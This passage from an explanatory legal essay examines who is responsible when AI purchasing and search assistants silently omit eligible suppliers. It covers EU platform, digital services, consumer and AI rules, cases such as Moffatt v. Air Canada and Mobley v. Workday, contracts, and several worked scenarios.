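| Assistant vendor | Query rewriting, reranking and default settings | The full log of each run, if it keeps one | Change a setting for every customer at once |
| Deployer | The choice of tool, its filters and how far buyers rely on it | What its buyers need and ask | Test the tool and invite an outside supplier |
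| Catalogue owner | Every field in a supplier's record | When each record last changed | Correct the record and rebuild the index |
| Supplier | Its website and the data it submits | What it can really make | Admit the crawler and send correct data |

The pump manufacturer both deploys the assistant and owns the catalogue, so its case is simpler than most. A vendor that rents its model is more constrained. The Autorité de la concurrence found that companies depend most on the model maker when they access the model through an API, so such a vendor may be able to see that the model leaves out a shop but be unable to change the model.

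The supplier can often provide the missing fact for almost nothing, but only if it knows that someone needs it.

### Disclosure of ranking criteria in the EU

The EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, comes closest to giving businesses a right to know how a ranking works. Article 5 requires marketplaces to describe in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description, but neither has to disclose its algorithm. Article 7 requires both to describe any different treatment they give their own goods or services, and Article 11 requires larger marketplaces to handle sellers' complaints free of charge.

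These descriptions are too general to explain one supplier's absence. A shop might learn that relevance to the query is a main parameter, but not that its record lists the wrong state. The regulation also protects only businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through the marketplace or search engine, so it wouldn't help a machine shop that sells to manufacturers, even in Europe.

The P2B Regulation is still in force, but much of it may soon be repealed. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to repeal most of it because the Digital Services Act (DSA) has supposedly made much of it redundant. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier note from the presidency of the Council of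 the EU proposed keeping some articles and reviewing them every three years. Repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the P2B Regulation to define a search engine (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*).

The redundancy claim is unconvincing for suppliers that are left out. The DSA requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, but this duty is meant to inform users. Hosting services must also give reasons when they demote content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. A shop that ranks just below the cutoff has broken no rule, so it is given no reasons.

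### Which assistants the Digital Services Act reaches

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

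It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because the chatbot can also answer from memory without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't count, OpenAI could omit any recommendations that ChatGPT makes from memory.

Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any stand-alone assistant. An assistant that only a company's own buyers can use is outside these rules.

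Researcher access is the most useful part of the DSA for studying silent exclusion. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data, possibly including pages that a search retrieved but the answer didn't cite. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. A university could make a similar request about small suppliers, but it would have to connect the research to a systemic risk. These risks include harm to consumer protection and media pluralism but not specifically unfairness to suppliers, so the university should probably argue that exclusion gives consumers a poorer choice.

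Article 54 of the DSA lets a service's users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. It is doubtful whether a shop counts as a user of a search engine that merely indexes its website.

### Consumer law and personal data

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires services that let consumers search offers from different traders to disclose their main ranking parameters. It also bans hiding that someone paid for a higher ranking. Search engines are exempt from the first rule because the P2B Regulation already covers them. If lawmakers repealed the P2B rule and kept the exemption, neither law would require a search engine to explain its ranking.

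On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would apply directly in every member state and let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It would also ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces for every trader that deals with consumers online. Accidentally leaving out an eligible product isn't obviously deceptive or manipulative, and the proposal doesn't cover purchases by companies.

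The Autorité de la concurrence wants France's consumer protection office to make sure existing consumer law and the DSA are applied to assistants. That would mainly help buyers. Some countries also let a trader's competitors sue over unfair practices, but the fifth shop competes with the four listed shops, not with the company behind the assistant.

Sole traders have additional rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which protects individuals. They can ask to see their records and have errors corrected, but a machine shop that operates as a company has no such rights under the GDPR. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing an automated credit score is itself a "decision" under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's ranking of freelancers might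 also count as a decision.

### What the AI Act requires of a purchasing assistant

Most of the obligations in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not choosing a company's suppliers. The provider of an ordinary purchasing assistant therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk standards for data quality and human oversight, and the deployer doesn't have to keep the system's logs for six months.

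Some lighter duties remain. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a machine-readable way. Makers of general-purpose models must document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. A provider could meet all these duties without testing whether its assistant leaves anyone out. The Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but the fifth shop's exclusion would not be one.

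The rules may differ if an assistant selects individuals, such as freelance engineers, because Annex III covers recruitment and "access to self-employment". The deployer would then have to tell the candidates about the system and, on request, explain its role in decisions that significantly affect them. Rijo reports that lawmakers have postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

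### Suing the deployer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C\$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

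The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a sensible answer to any deployer that blames its software. Moffatt lost money by relying on a false statement, but nobody told the fifth shop anything, so the decision gives the shop very little help.

A buyer could be in Moffatt's position. Suppose a marketplace's assistant tells the pump manufacturer that only four shops in Ohio hold a certain certificate, and the manufacturer therefore pays \$50 too much for each of 40 parts. The manufacturer could try to claim the \$2,000 from the marketplace if the marketplace's terms don't rule that out and a court thinks it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

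The fifth shop might have a claim if the assistant said something false about it, for instance that it had closed, but the shop would have to show that someone believed the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host. The journalist had recognised the error within about ninety minutes.

### Suing the vendor as the deployer's agent

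The most important case on vendors is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. Every application was rejected, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed his main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent". She reasoned that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In May 2025 she let other applicants join the age discrimination claims. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

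Two rulings in the summer of 2026 went mostly against Workday. On 22 June the judge held that Workday's liability under California's employment discrimination law doesn't depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the company can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The judge then refused to let Workday appeal early on a central question about the age claims, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

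Chang argues that a vendor's liability should depend on how much of the decision the customer has handed over. A vendor that supplies a searchable database only provides a tool, while one whose software rejects applicants before anyone sees them is an agent. Chang would also treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters can overrule its software's recommendations but almost never do. But a company that publishes a model's weights doesn't become the agent of an employer that runs the model itself.

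By this test, an assistant that shows a buyer four shops out of 200 looks a lot like an agent, since the buyer never sees the other 196. But being an agent matters only if the law protects the party that lost out. Mobley's surviving federal claims are about disparate impact, which means that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The statutes behind those claims protect workers and job applicants, not suppliers. A supplier would have to use Section 1981, which requires intentional race discrimination. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination and did not let him try again.

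A machine shop's owner could therefore have strong statistical evidence that an assistant leaves out Black-owned firms and still lose the case. If the owner proved intent, and that race caused the loss of an order, the shop could recover lost profits.

Chang also describes a 2026 lawsuit against another hiring vendor, Eightfold, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law gives individuals the right to see and dispute reports about them. The fifth shop needs the same right, but the law does not protect companies.

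### Product liability and lost profits

An index that drops suppliers is arguably a defective product, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a company that has lost orders gets nothing under it.

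Ohio's product liability statute has a similar gap, because it excludes economic loss from "harm". An ordinary negligence claim would probably also fail, since American courts generally don't award damages in tort for purely financial losses. One reason is that a single mistake can cost a huge number of businesses money.

French law is more open to such claims because it has no general bar on recovering purely financial losses and it compensates the loss of a real chance. A French supplier would still need to prove that somebody was at fault and that it had a real chance of getting the order. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

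Even if a court accepted the fifth shop's claim, the damages would be small. In the earlier example, correcting the shop's state raised its mention rate from zero to 3%. Suppose the manufacturer makes 24 purchases a year, each of the four named shops has an equal chance of winning, and an order brings \$4,000 in profit. The shop's expected loss per year is

$$24 \times 0.03 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \$4{,}000 = \$720$$

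An expert report on the assistant's logs would cost far more than that. If the same fault hid the shop from 500 similar buyers, the shop would lose \$360,000 a year, which would be worth suing over. A fault that widespread would most likely be in a shared index or model, so the shop would be suing a company it has no contract with.

### What the vendor's contract can settle

A contract between the vendor and the deployer can determine which of them pays for a fault. Vendors' standard terms commonly make the deployer responsible for checking outputs, exclude liability for lost profits and limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. The fifth shop isn't a party to the contract, so it generally can't enforce it.

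Chang expects contracts to solve much of the vendor liability problem, because Workday already negotiates indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal losses) with its more than ten thousand business customers. That makes sense in hiring, where applicants have valid claims. But an indemnity will rarely pay out for silent exclusion, because the excluded supplier will rarely have a claim.

Deployers should care more about clauses that help them find and fix faults. The vendor could agree to give the deployer the retrieved results, warn it before changing the model, rebuild the index on a fixed schedule and investigate reported omissions within, say, ten working days. A vendor that rents its search or model needs matching promises from its suppliers, or it may not be able to keep its own. A small purchasing department probably can't negotiate any of this, but it can prefer a product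 that already provides logs.

### Who ought to answer

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose the tool, benefits from the time saved, knows what it needs, and can leave a vendor that performs badly. But the deployer may have no way to see why a shop is missing. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control, and a purchasing employee with a faulty assistant could easily become one. It seems fairer to hold the deployer responsible for how much it relies on the list, because it can ask a shop outside the list for a quote without knowing anything about embeddings.

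Others would put the responsibility on the provider, which can see the cause and fix it for everyone. If 10,000 customers each spent \$960 compiling a list of eligible suppliers, they would spend \$9.6 million in total, and most still couldn't repair the fault they found. The provider could run a large audit for a fraction of that. Franck and Peitz also point out that a platform can steer choices in ways outsiders can't observe. This is a good reason to make the provider explain its results, but a weaker reason to make it pay for every absence, because it doesn't know which shops meet each customer's needs. A provider that faced damages for omissions might also pad its lists with poor matches or stop naming suppliers.

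In theory, dividing responsibility according to who controls each step avoids both problems, but in practice each firm can blame the next. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. The supplier needs one firm that must give it an answer. That firm should be the deployer for an internal assistant and the vendor for a public one, and it can then get the explanation from whichever firm caused the fault.

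Some people would say that nobody should answer for an unintended omission in an open market, and they have a strong argument against damages when the omission is isolated. Buyers overlooked good suppliers long before AI, and the fifth shop can still advertise or telephone the manufacturer. If an equally good shop gets the order, one firm's loss is roughly another's gain, which is also a common defence of the rule against recovering purely financial losses. The argument is much weaker when thousands of buyers use the same index, because the shop can no longer count on other buyers to find it. It no longer applies once the shop has reported the error, because leaving the record wrong after that is a choice.

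On balance, the duty to correct an error should be much broader than the duty to pay for it. A firm that controls the faulty step should have to fix it once someone reports it, even if no one intended the exclusion. Damages make more sense when a firm ignores the report, makes false statements or breaks a specific law.

### A stale internal catalogue

Suppose the fifth shop renews a certificate in March and uploads it to the pump manufacturer's supplier portal. The catalogue shows the new certificate, but the assistant still uses an index from January, so its filter for certified shops removes the fifth shop.

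The manufacturer should act first, because it owns the catalogue and could find the problem by comparing it with the index. If the vendor had promised to update the index every night, the manufacturer could demand a repair and perhaps some money back. The shop did everything it could but would probably recover nothing from either company. If the buyer were a public body, the shop might be able to challenge the purchase under procurement law, provided it found out in time.

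### A web assistant that misses regional firms

Suppose shoppers in France ask a public assistant for furniture makers, and it almost never names the ones in Brittany, because it searches in English and their websites are in French.

Each maker should first take a few minutes to check that its site allows the assistant's crawler. If the sites allow it, the vendor should act next, because it controls the language of the searches. The index operator needs to act only if the pages are missing from the index.

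The furniture makers are unlikely to win damages. They could sue for a lost chance under French law, but they would have to prove that a careful vendor would have searched in French and that sales would have followed. Because they sell to consumers, they could also consult the ranking description that the P2B Regulation requires search engines to provide. If the assistant is ChatGPT, researchers could ask OpenAI for data from January 2027, and this is more likely to establish the cause than a lawsuit by one furniture maker.

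### A marketplace assistant that omits its owner's rivals

Suppose a marketplace sells its own brand of batteries, and its shopping assistant never recommends a rival brand that sells well on the same site.

The marketplace should act first, because it has the catalogue, the index and the logs, and can rerun the questions with the brand names hidden. The rival is in a far better position than the fifth shop. It has a contract with the marketplace, so under the P2B Regulation it can complain and check whether the marketplace disclosed any special treatment of its own goods. It can also compare its sales before and after the assistant's launch.

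The marketplace may be liable for self-preferencing if it is a designated gatekeeper or a dominant firm. A smaller marketplace can generally favour its own batteries as long as it discloses this. A gatekeeper might reply that it rents the model from another company, and that the model favours the gatekeeper's batteries only because the brand appeared so often in its training data. That defence could reduce the fine but wouldn't excuse the breach.
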